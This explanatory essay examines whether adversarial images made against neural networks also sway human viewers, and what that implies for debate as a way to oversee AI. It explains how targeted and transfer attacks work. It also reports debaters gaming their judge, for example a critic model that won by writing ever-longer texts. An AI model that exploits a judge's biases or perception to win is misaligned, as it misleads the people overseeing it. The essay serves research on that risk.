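# From adversarial images to adversarial arguments: what human perceptual transfer results imply

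## Adversarial examples, transfer and debate before a judge

An adversarial example is an input deliberately constructed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. A classifier is anything that sorts inputs under labels. In most of the research, it is a neural network that labels photographs, and an attacker slightly changes a photograph's pixel values until the network's label changes, although a person still sees the same thing in the picture. A person who has to say "cat" or "dog" when a picture comes up is also a classifier. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that pictures that fool neural networks also slightly shift what people say they saw after a brief glimpse.

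The image results matter beyond vision science because people also serve as judges of AI systems. In debate, one proposed method for supervising advanced AI, two AI systems argue in front of a person, and the one the person believes is rewarded. Some researchers see the image results as a warning about such methods, because if optimisation can find pixels that mislead people, it may also find arguments that do. How seriously to take this warning depends on exactly what the image attacks do and what debate rewards.

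### What counts as an adversarial example

In the standard illustration of an adversarial example, a network correctly recognises a photograph of a panda. An attacker then adds a pattern too faint for an ordinary image file, with its 256 levels of brightness, to store, and the network labels the photograph a gibbon.

An adversarial example is defined by the mistake it causes, as Elsayed and colleagues explain. Cases like this one can suggest that a machine and a person must disagree about the image, but then nobody could make an adversarial example for a person, since a person's answer cannot differ from the human answer. People can still make mistakes. For example, whether a long number is prime has a correct answer, and a hurried person may get it wrong.

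For photographs the correct answer is harder to determine. Once an attacker has altered the pixels, the picture no longer records a real scene against which a label could be checked. Elsayed and colleagues assume that the right label is the one people gave the clean photograph, and that a small enough change does not alter it. This seems reasonable for their pictures, which viewers without a time limit generally still labelled as before, but it does not always hold. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that images from common attack methods fool people too, in which case the label used to score the network no longer matches what people see. Elsayed and colleagues add that anyone who wants to fool viewers with unlimited time will need a better source of truth than asking people to look. Arguments raise the same difficulty, because a judge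 can be called mistaken only if something other than the judge's verdict determines the right answer.

An adversarial example can be visible. A perturbation that changes what a person reports seeing has presumably changed something in what the person sees, so requiring it to be invisible would again rule out human victims by definition. The perturbations in the 2018 experiment were large enough for people to notice on the screen.

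Not every optical illusion is an adversarial example of this kind, and people knew about illusions long before neural networks. These errors were new in that a program found them by running an optimisation on machine-learning models, without a theory of human vision to predict which picture would work.

### How a targeted attack works

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, each between 0 and 255. A network takes in the grid and puts out a probability for every label it has. In a *targeted* attack the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, and the computation comes down to one line:

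$$\min_{X_{\text{adv}}} \; -\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid X_{\text{adv}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert X_{\text{adv}} - X \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $X$ is the original photograph, $X_{\text{adv}}$ the altered one, and $P$ the probability that the network assigns to the attacker's chosen label. The minus logarithm turns this probability into a penalty. The penalty is about 4.6 when the network gives the chosen label 1 per cent, about 0.7 at 50 per cent and almost nothing at 99 per cent, so driving the penalty down means driving the label up. The condition on the right limits the damage to the picture. The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε, the perturbation size, is the most that the attacker allows. In the main condition of their experiment Elsayed and colleagues set ε at 32. Every pixel in the picture may move,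 but none by more than about an eighth of the full range. (They write the condition as an equality, because they scaled up any perturbation that fell short of the limit, to keep the sizes uniform.)

Suppose the photograph shows a cat and the chosen label is "dog". ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which these networks trained, has labels for individual dog breeds but none for dogs in general, so the attacker adds up the probabilities of all the breeds. At the start the total is tiny. Because the attacker has the network's internal weights, they can use calculus to work out whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel value would reduce the penalty. The program moves every value by 2 in the direction that reduces it, brings any value that is now more than ε from the original back to that limit, and repeats the process with the altered picture. Each change has little effect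 alone, but the many changes all push the network towards "dog", and eventually it gives the cat that label.

Elsayed and colleagues noticed, informally and without a controlled test, that the attack tends to break up or strengthen the edges of objects, alter texture, and use dark regions, where a small change is more visible. The finished pictures therefore don't look like ordinary images covered in static. The paper includes one picture of a cat that still looks somewhat like a dog however long one looks at it, but acknowledges that this example is unusually favourable. The cat already resembled a dog before the attack, the picture was left out of the experiment, and the typical picture did not fool people who had time to look at it.

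### Surrogates, ensembles and transfer

Every step of that procedure uses the network's weights, and nobody has the weights of a brain. Attackers who want to fool a company's closed system have the same problem. They usually compute the attack on a model they can inspect, which *Defense That Attacks* (2025) and much of the literature call a *surrogate*, and then try the result on the target system. *Transfer* is the success of an attack on a system other than the one used to compute it, and it happens often enough to be useful. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), an attacker can train a model on the same photographs as the unknown system, or on photographs of the same kind, and images that fool that model then have a good chance of fooling the unknown one.

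The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes that targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen label, transfer much less readily than untargeted attacks, which settle for any wrong label. The remedy is to attack an *ensemble* of several surrogate models, looking for a single perturbation that works on all of them. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) describes the test that made this method popular, in which one of five networks is held out and images optimised against the other four are tried on it. Untargeted attacks transferred almost perfectly. The ensemble helped targeted attacks, but some images failed to produce the chosen label even in the networks used to make them, and the quicker gradient methods gained nothing from the extra models.

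*Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) compares using more surrogates to training on more data. More surrogates help because a perturbation that has to work on ten networks can't rely on the quirks of any one of them and must exploit weaknesses they share. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an influential explanation of these shared weaknesses, which is that adversarial perturbations contain patterns that really do go with the wrong label in ordinary photographs, so different networks learn them independently. If this is right, transfer to people depends on whether human vision uses some of the same patterns, and it might use only a few.

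Elsayed and colleagues built an ensemble of ten networks and, for the main part of the experiment, kept only the pictures that fooled all ten. They put a layer in front of the networks that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does, so that the attack could not rely on detail the retina would lose. Before showing the pictures to people, they tested them on two networks outside the ensemble, and the attack succeeded between 57 and 89 per cent of the time, depending on the network, the type of picture and the condition. When they flipped the same perturbations upside down before adding them, the networks changed their answer in at most 1.5 per cent of cases, so the loss of image quality cannot explain the success. The success rates are a slightly optimistic guide to what might happen with people, because both outside networks have the same architecture as members of the ensemble, while a brain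 is much less similar to them.

An attacker can also target a closed system by sending it inputs and learning from the answers. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports that a targeted attack by blind search can take up to millions of queries. A participant in the 2018 experiment saw only 140 to 950 pictures, so blind search over pixels is hopeless with a person in the loop, which is why this whole line of work relies on transfer. But the 2022 paper reduces the number to about three queries on average by using the answers only to adjust the weighting of an ensemble of twenty surrogates. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* mentions a related method, in which the attacker uses the answers to train a copy of the system. These attacks targeted machines, and it would be rash to apply the numbers to people. Still, the results suggest that a modest amount of human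 feedback could greatly help an attacker who has a good model of how people choose.

### Debate, and what its training searches for

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot check unaided. Two systems receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, a person reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one side's gain is the other's loss. In their example the question is where to go on holiday. One system says Alaska, the other Bali, the first objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and the second replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge did not have to know anything about passports at the outset. The hope rests on a claim that Irving and colleagues state outright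 and regard as an empirical matter: in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Eight years on, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still counts debate among the primary approaches to *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising systems whose work is too complex for people to judge directly. (The word has a second use, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out, for methods in which several models discuss a question and take a vote. Those have no judge to mislead.)

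Debate training maximises the judge's verdict, much as the attack on the cat maximises the probability of "dog". In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the judge is a weaker language model that votes eight times on each exchange. One debater's reward is its share of the votes, and the other gets the remainder. Training then adjusts the debaters' weights to raise their rewards, so the search runs over ways of arguing instead of over the pixels of one picture. Good evidence raises the reward if the judge is any good, but so does anything else that sways the judge. In early runs one debater, the critic, wrote longer and longer texts until it won almost every exchange, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that some such outcome is probably the default unless designers restrict the players.

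The term *judge hacking* also applies when the judge is a person. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses it for AI systems' exploitation of people's prior beliefs, intuitions and biases. Soon after debate was proposed, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) remarked that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge.

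Irving and colleagues would partly resist the comparison with an attack. They note that neither debater has to defend a falsehood and that both may argue for the same answer, so neither player's job is to fool the human. Their paper also has a section on why training a superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous. These points are compatible because the rules don't reward deception itself, but a debater gets the same reward for winning with a deception as for winning with the truth. Which of them wins more often depends on the judge and the opponent.

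The original design even includes a surrogate judge. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the human verdict and letting it judge most of the debates. The debaters would then train mostly with this model as judge, and any tricks they learned might or might not transfer to the human. Irving and colleagues propose to measure the gap between the two judges by showing both the same debates. This would catch tricks that work only on the model, but not tricks that work on both.

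The one experiment in their paper is surprisingly similar to the image attacks. The judge was a network that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and two debaters, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing which pixels it received. Neither could falsify a pixel, so the liar could mislead the judge only through the choice of pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 per cent on random pixels to 88.9 per cent. The lies that still succeeded were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9; it was particularly easy, for instance, to pass off a 4 as a 9.

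Recent evidence on debate with human judges is mixed. Carro and colleagues found that reading a debate made people more accurate, while Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that rhetorical devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them. Neither experiment trained its debaters against people for long, which is the situation the warning is about. The image experiments used heavy optimisation, and some of its effect carried over to people, but they saw each photograph for only a fraction of a second and had nobody to point out their mistakes. Do these results tell us anything about what weaknesses a long search through arguments would find in a human judge?

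## What the experiments on human observers found

Most of the evidence comes from two papers whose teams overlap. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues flashed one picture at a time and asked people to label it quickly. In 2023, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed two nearly identical pictures side by side, let people look for as long as they wanted, and asked which looked more like a cat. The usual summary, that adversarial pictures affect people who see them for a fraction of a second, leaves out the experiments with unlimited viewing time. It also leaves out whether either of the answers on offer was right, which matters at least as much as viewing time. In some tasks the picture showed the right answer, while in others neither answer was right and people had to pick one anyway. People are much easier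 to sway when the picture supports neither answer than when they can see the right one.

### One picture for 63 milliseconds

The 38 participants in the 2018 experiment sat in a dimly lit room, 61 centimetres from a screen. They looked at a cross in the middle of the screen for between half a second and a second. A picture about 15 centimetres wide then appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed immediately by ten random high-contrast patterns lasting 20 milliseconds each. These patterns, which psychologists call a *mask*, interrupt the brain's work on the picture, which would otherwise continue briefly after it disappeared. The deadline for pressing one of two buttons was a little over two seconds after the mask.

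Each session used a single pair of labels. 35 people sorted cats from dogs, 24 sorted spiders from snakes and 32 sorted broccoli from cabbage, and many of them did more than one pair. Some pictures were clean photographs. Others had a perturbation with ε = 32, computed on the ten networks with their simulated retina, that made the networks swap one label of the pair for the other. Elsayed and colleagues left out photographs whose colours revealed the answer, mainly those with large green lawns, nearly all of which showed dogs.

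The experimenters showed the pictures so briefly for two reasons. First, people given enough time label almost every photograph correctly, and a small effect is hard to detect in a score close to 100 per cent. When they see a photograph for only 63 milliseconds, they make mistakes even on clean ones, so a small effect can show. Second, the visual cortex has many connections that carry signals from later stages of processing back to earlier ones, and the ten networks have none. A very short exposure leaves little time for these signals, so the brain should work more like the networks. The short exposure makes an effect easier to find, but it also makes the experiment a poor guide to how often people would make such mistakes in ordinary life.

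Participants made more mistakes on the adversarial pictures than on the clean ones. This result means little without further tests, because almost anything added to a photograph makes it harder to recognise.

### Damage or direction

The first control therefore used the upside-down perturbations that had hardly affected the networks. They are as strong as the originals, but their parts no longer line up with the edges and surfaces they were computed for. Participants still made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. The difference was clear for the pets and the vegetables and borderline for the spiders and snakes. Veerabadran and colleagues later estimated that error rates were on average 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the adversarial pictures than with the flipped ones (95 per cent confidence interval). By comparison, the adversarial pictures had fooled networks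 outside the ensemble more than half the time.

The pictures with the flipped perturbation rule out that any noise of this strength would have had the same effect, but the original perturbation may still have hidden the features that identify the animal. For example, it might line up with a cat's ears and whiskers and obscure them, while the flipped version misses them. A viewer who couldn't recognise the animal and had only two buttons would then press "dog" about half the time, which would raise the error rate even though nothing in the picture looked like a dog.

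Elsayed and colleagues controlled for image damage by showing pictures that matched neither available label. In a session on cats and dogs, for example, they might show an aeroplane with a perturbation computed to make networks call it a dog. Damage alone would give people no reason to prefer "dog" to "cat". Half of these perturbations targeted each label, so people who ignored them would choose the targeted label half the time. Participants chose it significantly more often in all three image groups, most often with spiders and snakes and least often with vegetables. The perturbations must therefore have contained something that people's visual systems treated as a hint of the targeted label.

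The attack was slightly easier in this condition, which used a slightly larger perturbation (ε = 40). *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, adds that a picture qualified here if it fooled seven of the ten networks, while the pictures with a correct answer had to fool all ten. Because the two results come from different pictures with different perturbation sizes, subtracting one from the other doesn't show how much of the extra error was damage.

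The averages also hide large differences between pictures. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues' slides for a September 2018 talk, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Human*, include a picture of a dog perturbed towards "cat". All seven people who saw the adversarial version called it a cat, compared with two of the seven who saw the clean photograph and one of the six who saw the flipped version. This picture was chosen as an example and shown to very few people, so the result can't be used to estimate the size of the effect, but it does suggest that an attacker who could test pictures on people and keep the most effective ones would do better than the average.

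One of the conference reviewers of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues suspected that the results came from the choice of labels, since cats and dogs look alike in a glimpse and people would confuse them anyway. The design mostly rules this out. A general likeness between cats and dogs can't explain why people looking at an aeroplane lean towards whichever label the attacker picked, and the flipped pictures used the same pairs of animals. But the members of each pair do look fairly similar, so the experiment doesn't show whether a perturbation would make a hurried viewer mistake a cat for a truck.

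Another reviewer wondered whether people had pressed the wrong button, since the labels assigned to the buttons changed from session to session. The published version describes labels next to the buttons and practice trials with long exposures and feedback. Such mistakes would also have affected all the conditions alike. The same reviewer suggested varying the time limit, which would have been valuable because an experiment with only 63 and 71 milliseconds cannot show how fast the effect fades as people get longer to look.

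### Response times

Response times add a little to this. When neither button was correct, participants answered fastest in the spider and snake group, where the perturbation swayed them most, and slowest in the vegetable group, where it swayed them least. Elsayed and colleagues say this fits with people feeling more confident when the perturbation worked better. A correlation across three groups is weak evidence, since people may be quicker to answer about spiders than about vegetables, but the researchers also report the same relation within the groups.

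When one of the buttons was correct, the pattern reversed, and people took longer over adversarial pictures than over clean or flipped ones, although only two of the comparisons reached statistical significance. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the features of the real cat and the hints of a dog compete, which makes people slower and less confident. On this reading, the perturbation helps people decide only when they have no better evidence. This is plausible, but nobody asked the participants how confident they were.

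### What happened without a time limit

Elsayed and colleagues offer only weak evidence that people with no time limit still gave the original label. They invite readers to check by looking at the printed examples, and they report a survey in which 13 participants looked at one picture, a spider perturbed towards "snake", at leisure after the experiment. Four of the six people who had seen it briefly called it a snake, but none of the 13 did in the survey. Their slides conclude that transfer to people "mostly vanishes" with long viewing, which is a broad conclusion to draw from a survey of one picture.

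Experiment 1 in the 2023 paper is the brief-exposure experiment from 2018, with the same participants, so it is not a replication. Veerabadran and colleagues note in their data availability statement that the 2018 paper first presented it. The 38 participants saw masked pictures for 63 milliseconds, with 35, 24 and 32 of them in the three groups. The statistics treat the 91 combinations of person and label pair much as if they came from 91 people, which may make the estimate look a little more precise than it is.

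The 2023 paper adds a version of the cat-or-dog task without a time limit, completed by 50 people recruited online. They gave the wrong answer for 13.5 per cent of the adversarial pictures and 8.9 per cent of the control pictures. People with enough time therefore get the great majority of these pictures right, as the 2018 paper claimed, but they still make more errors on the adversarial pictures than on the controls. The gap of 4.6 points is within the range of 4 to 9 points for the brief exposures. The comparison is only rough, because that range covers all three pairs of labels and comes from laboratory volunteers rather than people working online for pay. It is still a reason to doubt that the extra errors depend entirely on the short exposure.

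Veerabadran and colleagues interpret these numbers differently. With ε = 32, the perturbation may cover up the parts of the picture that distinguish a cat from a dog, and extra viewing time doesn't help people see parts that are covered. They accept that some of the effect in the brief experiment could have the same cause. For example, suppose the perturbation made the animal unrecognisable in about 9 of every 100 viewings that would otherwise have led to a correct answer. People would guess in those cases and be wrong half the time, so the error rate would rise by about 4.6 points even if nobody saw anything dog-like in the picture.

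They have two further reservations about the 2018 design. First, attacks on networks typically use perturbations much smaller than 32. Second, with only two buttons, someone who sees a fox has to report a cat or a dog, so the experimenter never learns that they saw something else. The aeroplane condition partly addresses the second reservation because it shows a pull towards a particular label, but it also relied on large perturbations and brief exposures. The experimenters needed a different task to find out whether small perturbations affect people who have time to look properly.

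### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

If you show someone a faintly perturbed photograph of an omelette and ask what it is, they will almost certainly say an omelette, whether the perturbation has a small effect or none. Experiments 2 to 4 therefore show two versions of the same photograph with different perturbations, and ask a question that the photograph itself doesn't answer. In one case both versions show the same omelette, and the question is which looks more cat-like. Because the omelette is the same in both, even a small effect of the perturbations can decide the answer.

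Participants made a *forced choice*, meaning they couldn't answer "neither". Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, explain that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. If they had been, they would have picked each version half the time on average. A rate reliably above 50 per cent for the version that the networks rate as more cat-like means that the perturbation influenced the choice, whether or not anyone noticed.

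The pictures stayed on the screen until the participant answered, with no mask or time limit. The experiments used perturbation sizes of 2, 4, 8 and 16, the largest of which was half the size used in 2018. Veerabadran and colleagues computed the perturbations on six networks. Because online participants sit at different distances from different screens, the researchers searched for perturbations that still worked when the picture was rotated, shrunk or shifted. They kept the simulated retina but found no reliably strong benefit from it. Each target label or pair of labels had about 100 participants, for totals of 389 in Experiment 2, 396 in Experiment 3 and 389 in Experiment 4. Each participant made 104 choices. Eight of these were checks with an obvious answer, such as an unaltered dog beside an unaltered cat, and the researchers dropped anyone who failed one (or two in Experiment 4).

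The three experiments differ in what they put side by side:

| Experiment | The two versions of the picture | Question | Excess over 50 per cent (95 per cent interval) | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat perturbed to look more like a cat to networks, and the same cat perturbed to look less like one | Which is more cat-like? | 3 to 5 points | One perturbation may sharpen the cat and the other blur it |
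| 3 | An omelette perturbed towards "cat", and the same omelette with that perturbation mirrored left to right | Which is more cat-like? | 5 to 7 points | People may pick the picture that looks more distorted |
| 4 | An omelette perturbed towards "cat", and the same omelette perturbed towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like? In other blocks of trials: which is more truck-like? | 5 to 7 points | People may differ in what they take such an odd question to mean |

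People in Experiment 2 answered the most natural question, but a picture of a cat might look more cat-like to them just because it is sharper. Experiment 3 removes this problem by adding the same perturbation to both versions of the picture, as computed in one and mirrored left to right in the other. This is a stricter control than the upside-down perturbation used in 2018, because the left and right halves of a photograph resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. People asked which picture of an omelette looks more like a cat might still just choose the stranger-looking one, so Veerabadran and colleagues checked this separately. People did find the adversarial versions more distorted, but their choices in Experiment 3 did not follow the distortion.

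Experiment 4 gives the strongest evidence, because it shows people the same two pictures with two different questions. Someone who always picked the more distorted, sharper or higher-contrast picture would choose the same one for both questions, agree with the networks on only one of them, and average 50 per cent. To score above 50 per cent, people's choices have to depend on whether the question is about cats or trucks. The label pairs, which were cat and truck, sheep and chair, dog and bottle, and elephant and clock, also partly address the 2018 reviewer's complaint about lookalikes.

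The experimenters asked participants to use their own perceptual judgment, but also told them that their answers would be compared with those of a machine doing the same task. Some participants may therefore have tried to guess what a machine would say. Veerabadran and colleagues raise a similar worry about earlier studies with cruder manipulations, in which a person could make an educated guess about how somebody else would answer. Such guessing might still play some part at ε = 16, but at ε = 2 there is hardly anything visible to base a guess on.

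In each experiment, every target label or pair produced a bias above chance, though some produced more than others, and the bias grew with the perturbation size. Even with ε = 2, it was reliably above zero in all three experiments. The effect in Experiment 4 doesn't seem to come from a few unusual pictures, since the strength of the bias followed a roughly bell-shaped distribution across pictures, as one would expect of a general tendency. The effects disappeared when the analysts shuffled the data at random.

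Such small differences can be so certain because participants made so many choices. In Experiment 4, 389 people each made 96 choices, not counting the checks, for a total of about 37,000. A fair coin tossed that many times would nearly always land heads within about half a percentage point of 50 per cent. An average of 56 per cent is therefore far beyond chance, although a participant at that average would agree with the networks on only about six more of the 96 choices than someone tossing a coin.

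Pictures that had a stronger effect on a network outside the ensemble also tended, slightly, to have a stronger effect on people. The rank correlation between the two effects was 0.13 in Experiment 2, 0.29 in Experiment 3 and 0.18 in Experiment 4, where 1 is perfect agreement. An attacker could therefore use such a network to pick out promising pictures, but it would only weakly predict which ones would work on people. A fifth experiment tested which kinds of network produce more effective perturbations.

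### Bias and reversal

For the smallest perturbations in Experiment 4, Veerabadran and colleagues compare people with a network that was not used to compute the attack. People chose the version that agreed with the attack 52 per cent of the time, and the network did so 85.3 per cent of the time. Someone who ignored the perturbation would score 50 per cent, so people were 2 percentage points above chance and the network was 35.3 points above it.

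To correct for this, suppose that a share $s$ of all choices follows the perturbation and the rest are coin flips. Half of the coin flips agree with the perturbation by luck, so the rate of agreement is

$$s + \frac{1 - s}{2} = 0.5 + \frac{s}{2}$$

The human rate of 52 per cent gives $s$ = 4 per cent, so on this measure the perturbation determined about one human choice in 25. The network rate of 85.3 per cent gives $s$ = 70.6 per cent, or about seven choices in ten, which is nearly 18 times the human share. The intervals in the table, which average over all four perturbation sizes, correspond to an $s$ of 6 to 10 per cent in Experiment 2 and 10 to 14 per cent in Experiments 3 and 4.

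Inattention explains some of the difference, because people who aren't looking choose at random, which moves the average towards 50 per cent. Veerabadran and colleagues call this a minor factor, and the formula supports them. If a fifth of the choices had been inattentive, $s$ among the rest would rise only from 4 to 5 per cent. For attentive people to match the network, about 94 per cent of all choices would have to have been inattentive, and people who paid so little attention would be unlikely to have passed the checks.

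The number $s$ expresses a rate and doesn't describe how individuals made their choices. The same 52 per cent could come from a few people whom the perturbations affected strongly or from a very slight bias in everyone. $s$ is also a net figure. If 7 per cent of choices followed the perturbation and 3 per cent went against it, the result would still be 52 per cent. Most importantly, $s$ comes from a task in which the picture gave people no other reason to choose one side, so it does not mean that 4 per cent of viewers would call the omelette a cat.

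A perturbation might cause a *bias* or a *reversal*. A bias is a shift in people's choices when the evidence in front of them does not settle the answer. A reversal is a change from the right answer to a wrong one when the evidence does settle it. Experiments 2 to 4 and the 2018 condition with the aeroplane measure bias. The ordinary cat-or-dog trials test for reversals, but the version without a time limit is the better test, because a 63-millisecond glimpse of even a clean photograph often gives people too little evidence to settle the answer.

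The size of the bias does not determine how often a perturbation reverses people's answers, and a simple model shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a viewer adds up the evidence for each answer, with some normally distributed random error, and picks the answer with the higher total. To turn an even choice into one of 52 to 48, a perturbation has to shift the balance by about a twentieth of the standard deviation of that error. The same shift would raise the error rate of a viewer who is otherwise right 90 per cent of the time from 10 per cent to about 10.9 per cent. For a viewer who is otherwise right 99 per cent of the time, it would rise from 1 per cent to about 1.14 per cent. These figures are illustrations, not measurements, and a larger perturbation would shift the balance further. But they show why a perturbation can have a measurable effect on people choosing between two omelettes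 and almost none on people who are asked what is on the plate. They also show why the 2018 experiment needed hurried viewers, whose answers were uncertain enough for a small shift in the evidence to change them.

The direct evidence on reversals with small perturbations agrees with this. People made relatively few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single adversarial pictures, even at ε = 16, the largest perturbation size in these experiments. Elsayed and Mozer also write that people still see the original class clearly where machines no longer identify it. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that people's labels were highly stable under small perturbations from standard networks, which leaves open what an attacker with a better surrogate could do. The 4.6-point gap between adversarial and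 control pictures of cats and dogs is the only measurement without a time limit that suggests reversals. It comes from a single pair of animals and a perturbation size of 32, and some or all of it may reflect people guessing at animals they could no longer make out.

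## Why the measured effect is small

At ε = 2, the perturbation determined about one in 25 human choices and about seven in ten of a network's. One explanation is that human vision resists small changes to a picture, so no perturbation of this size would do much better. Another is that the networks used as surrogates are poor models of human vision, so the attack mostly exploited weaknesses that people don't share. If the surrogates are the problem, an attacker with a better one could have a much larger effect on the same people with perturbations of the same size.

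Veerabadran and colleagues list four differences between people and standard networks that may account for the weak human response. People learn from a much richer world than a collection of labelled photographs. They use vision for many purposes besides naming objects, they represent depth and separate objects, and their visual cortex has connections that run sideways and backwards as well as forwards. Networks tend to become harder to attack when researchers give them more training data, several tasks at once or some of this structure. This fits both explanations of the small effect, because these features should make a brain harder to fool, and networks that lack them are worse guides to how one might fool it.

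To separate the explanations, an experimenter has to keep the photographs, the perturbation size and the task the same and change only the surrogate.

### Networks trained to resist attacks

Gaziv and colleagues made this comparison in 2023, using networks that had gone through *adversarial training*, in which a program attacks the pictures as the network learns and the network must still label them correctly. The network can then no longer rely on patterns that a faint change would reverse. Earlier evidence suggested that such networks might make better surrogates. Attacks on them tend to look meaningful to people, while attacks on standard networks look like noise. The internal activity of adversarially trained networks is also closer to recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys.

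The experiment used four versions of ResNet50, a common image classifier. One had standard training, and the other three had adversarial training against perturbations of increasing size. Each version served as the surrogate for altering the same photographs. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw one picture at a time for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen instead of a mask. They then chose one of nine labels (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect) with no deadline. Random guesses would be right about 11 per cent of the time.

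Perturbations made with the standard network as the surrogate had almost no effect on people's answers, even at the top of the range that Gaziv and colleagues call low. At the same size limit, perturbations made with the best adversarially trained network stopped people from naming the animal in the original photograph in about 90 per cent of answers. When the attack aimed at one of the other eight labels, people chose that label about 60 per cent of the time. For ordinary photographs from the internet and social media, the rate was 55 per cent.

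Two controls show that the size of the change can't explain this. The supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the conference version of the paper, reports that people's error rate was 13.4 per cent with random noise of the same size, compared with 11.6 per cent on clean photographs. Gaziv and colleagues also mixed in real photographs of the target animal up to the same limit, and people chose the target no more often than before.

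In this experiment, the effect depended almost entirely on the choice of surrogate. Someone who had tested only the standard network would have wrongly concluded that people are immune to changes of this size.

Human vision still seems harder to disturb than the best surrogate. Changing people's answers at a given rate took roughly twice as much perturbation as changing those of a second network of the same type. More adversarial training did not keep improving the surrogate. For a given perturbation size, the version trained against the largest perturbations changed people's answers less than the version trained against mid-sized ones.

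### How small were these changes?

The earlier experiments used ε to limit the change to each pixel value, whereas Gaziv and colleagues limit the total change to the picture. They measure this total with the *ℓ2 norm*, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value. The perturbations behind the 90 and 60 per cent figures had a norm of 30.

The two scales can be compared. Each picture had 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers, all between 0 and 1. If every number moves by the full ε, the norm is

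$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2 = \frac{\varepsilon}{255}\,\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 1.52\,\varepsilon$$

where δ is the perturbation. For pictures of this size, ε = 2 therefore allows a norm of at most about 3, and ε = 16 allows at most about 24. A norm of 30 corresponds to a typical change of about 20 brightness levels in every value. That is ten times the smallest perturbation that Veerabadran and colleagues used and somewhat more than their largest, though less than the ε = 32 of the 2018 experiment could allow.

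Even this comparison understates the attacker's freedom under a limit on the total change, because the attacker can leave most of the picture alone and concentrate the change in a few places. If only a tenth of the values change, each can move by about 62 levels, which is enough to draw part of an animal. A limit of ε = 16 prevents this by capping the change to each value at 16 levels.

Gaziv and colleagues call a norm of 30 low because random noise of that size barely affects people and because two unrelated photographs typically lie about 130 apart. But 30 is nearly a quarter of that distance. Their result is strong evidence that standard surrogates can miss a large effect, but much weaker evidence about ε = 2, where the attacker can change the image only a tenth as much and can't concentrate the change.

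The standard network's failure here is consistent with the small biases that Veerabadran and colleagues measured, because biases of that size would not show up when people simply name a clearly visible animal.

### Do other surrogates do better?

Veerabadran and colleagues also compared surrogates, using perturbations closer in size to those that had a small effect on people. Most of the networks in this research are *convolutional*. They pass small filters over the picture and combine what the filters find, layer by layer. A *self-attention* network cuts the picture into patches and lets every patch influence every other from the start. These networks depend somewhat more on shape and less on texture, as people do. The researchers trained one network of each type on the same data, and the two were about equally accurate.

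The researchers first repeated Experiment 4, in which people answer two different questions about the same pair of pictures. People made the choice the attack was designed to produce 51.5 per cent of the time when the perturbations came from the convolutional network and 52.5 per cent of the time when they came from the self-attention network. The one-point difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062).

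Experiment 5 then compared the two surrogates directly. Its 396 participants saw the same photograph perturbed by each network towards, for example, "cat", with ε = 16, and chose the more cat-like version. They preferred the self-attention version by a reported 10 to 13 percentage points. The self-attention network's perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people slightly tended to prefer whichever version had the stronger edges.

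Experiment 5 doesn't prove that self-attention networks are better models of human vision, because it lacks a control that Experiment 4 has. Both versions aim at the same label, so a person who picked the picture with the more noticeable structure would favour the self-attention network whatever the question was. The researchers ruled out differences in brightness and contrast, but stronger edges could be noticeable for other reasons. The repeat of Experiment 4 controls for this, and there the better surrogate gained a point at most. Changing the architecture seems to have mattered far less than adversarial training did, although the two comparisons used different tasks and sizes.

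Evidence from inside the brain points to a larger effect. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from three macaques' inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that supports object recognition. On the first day, they recorded how a few sites, typically ten, responded to natural images. Overnight, they fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to those responses and used it to compute image perturbations that should raise activity at chosen sites without changing it at the others. On the second day, they showed the monkeys new images with and without the perturbations.

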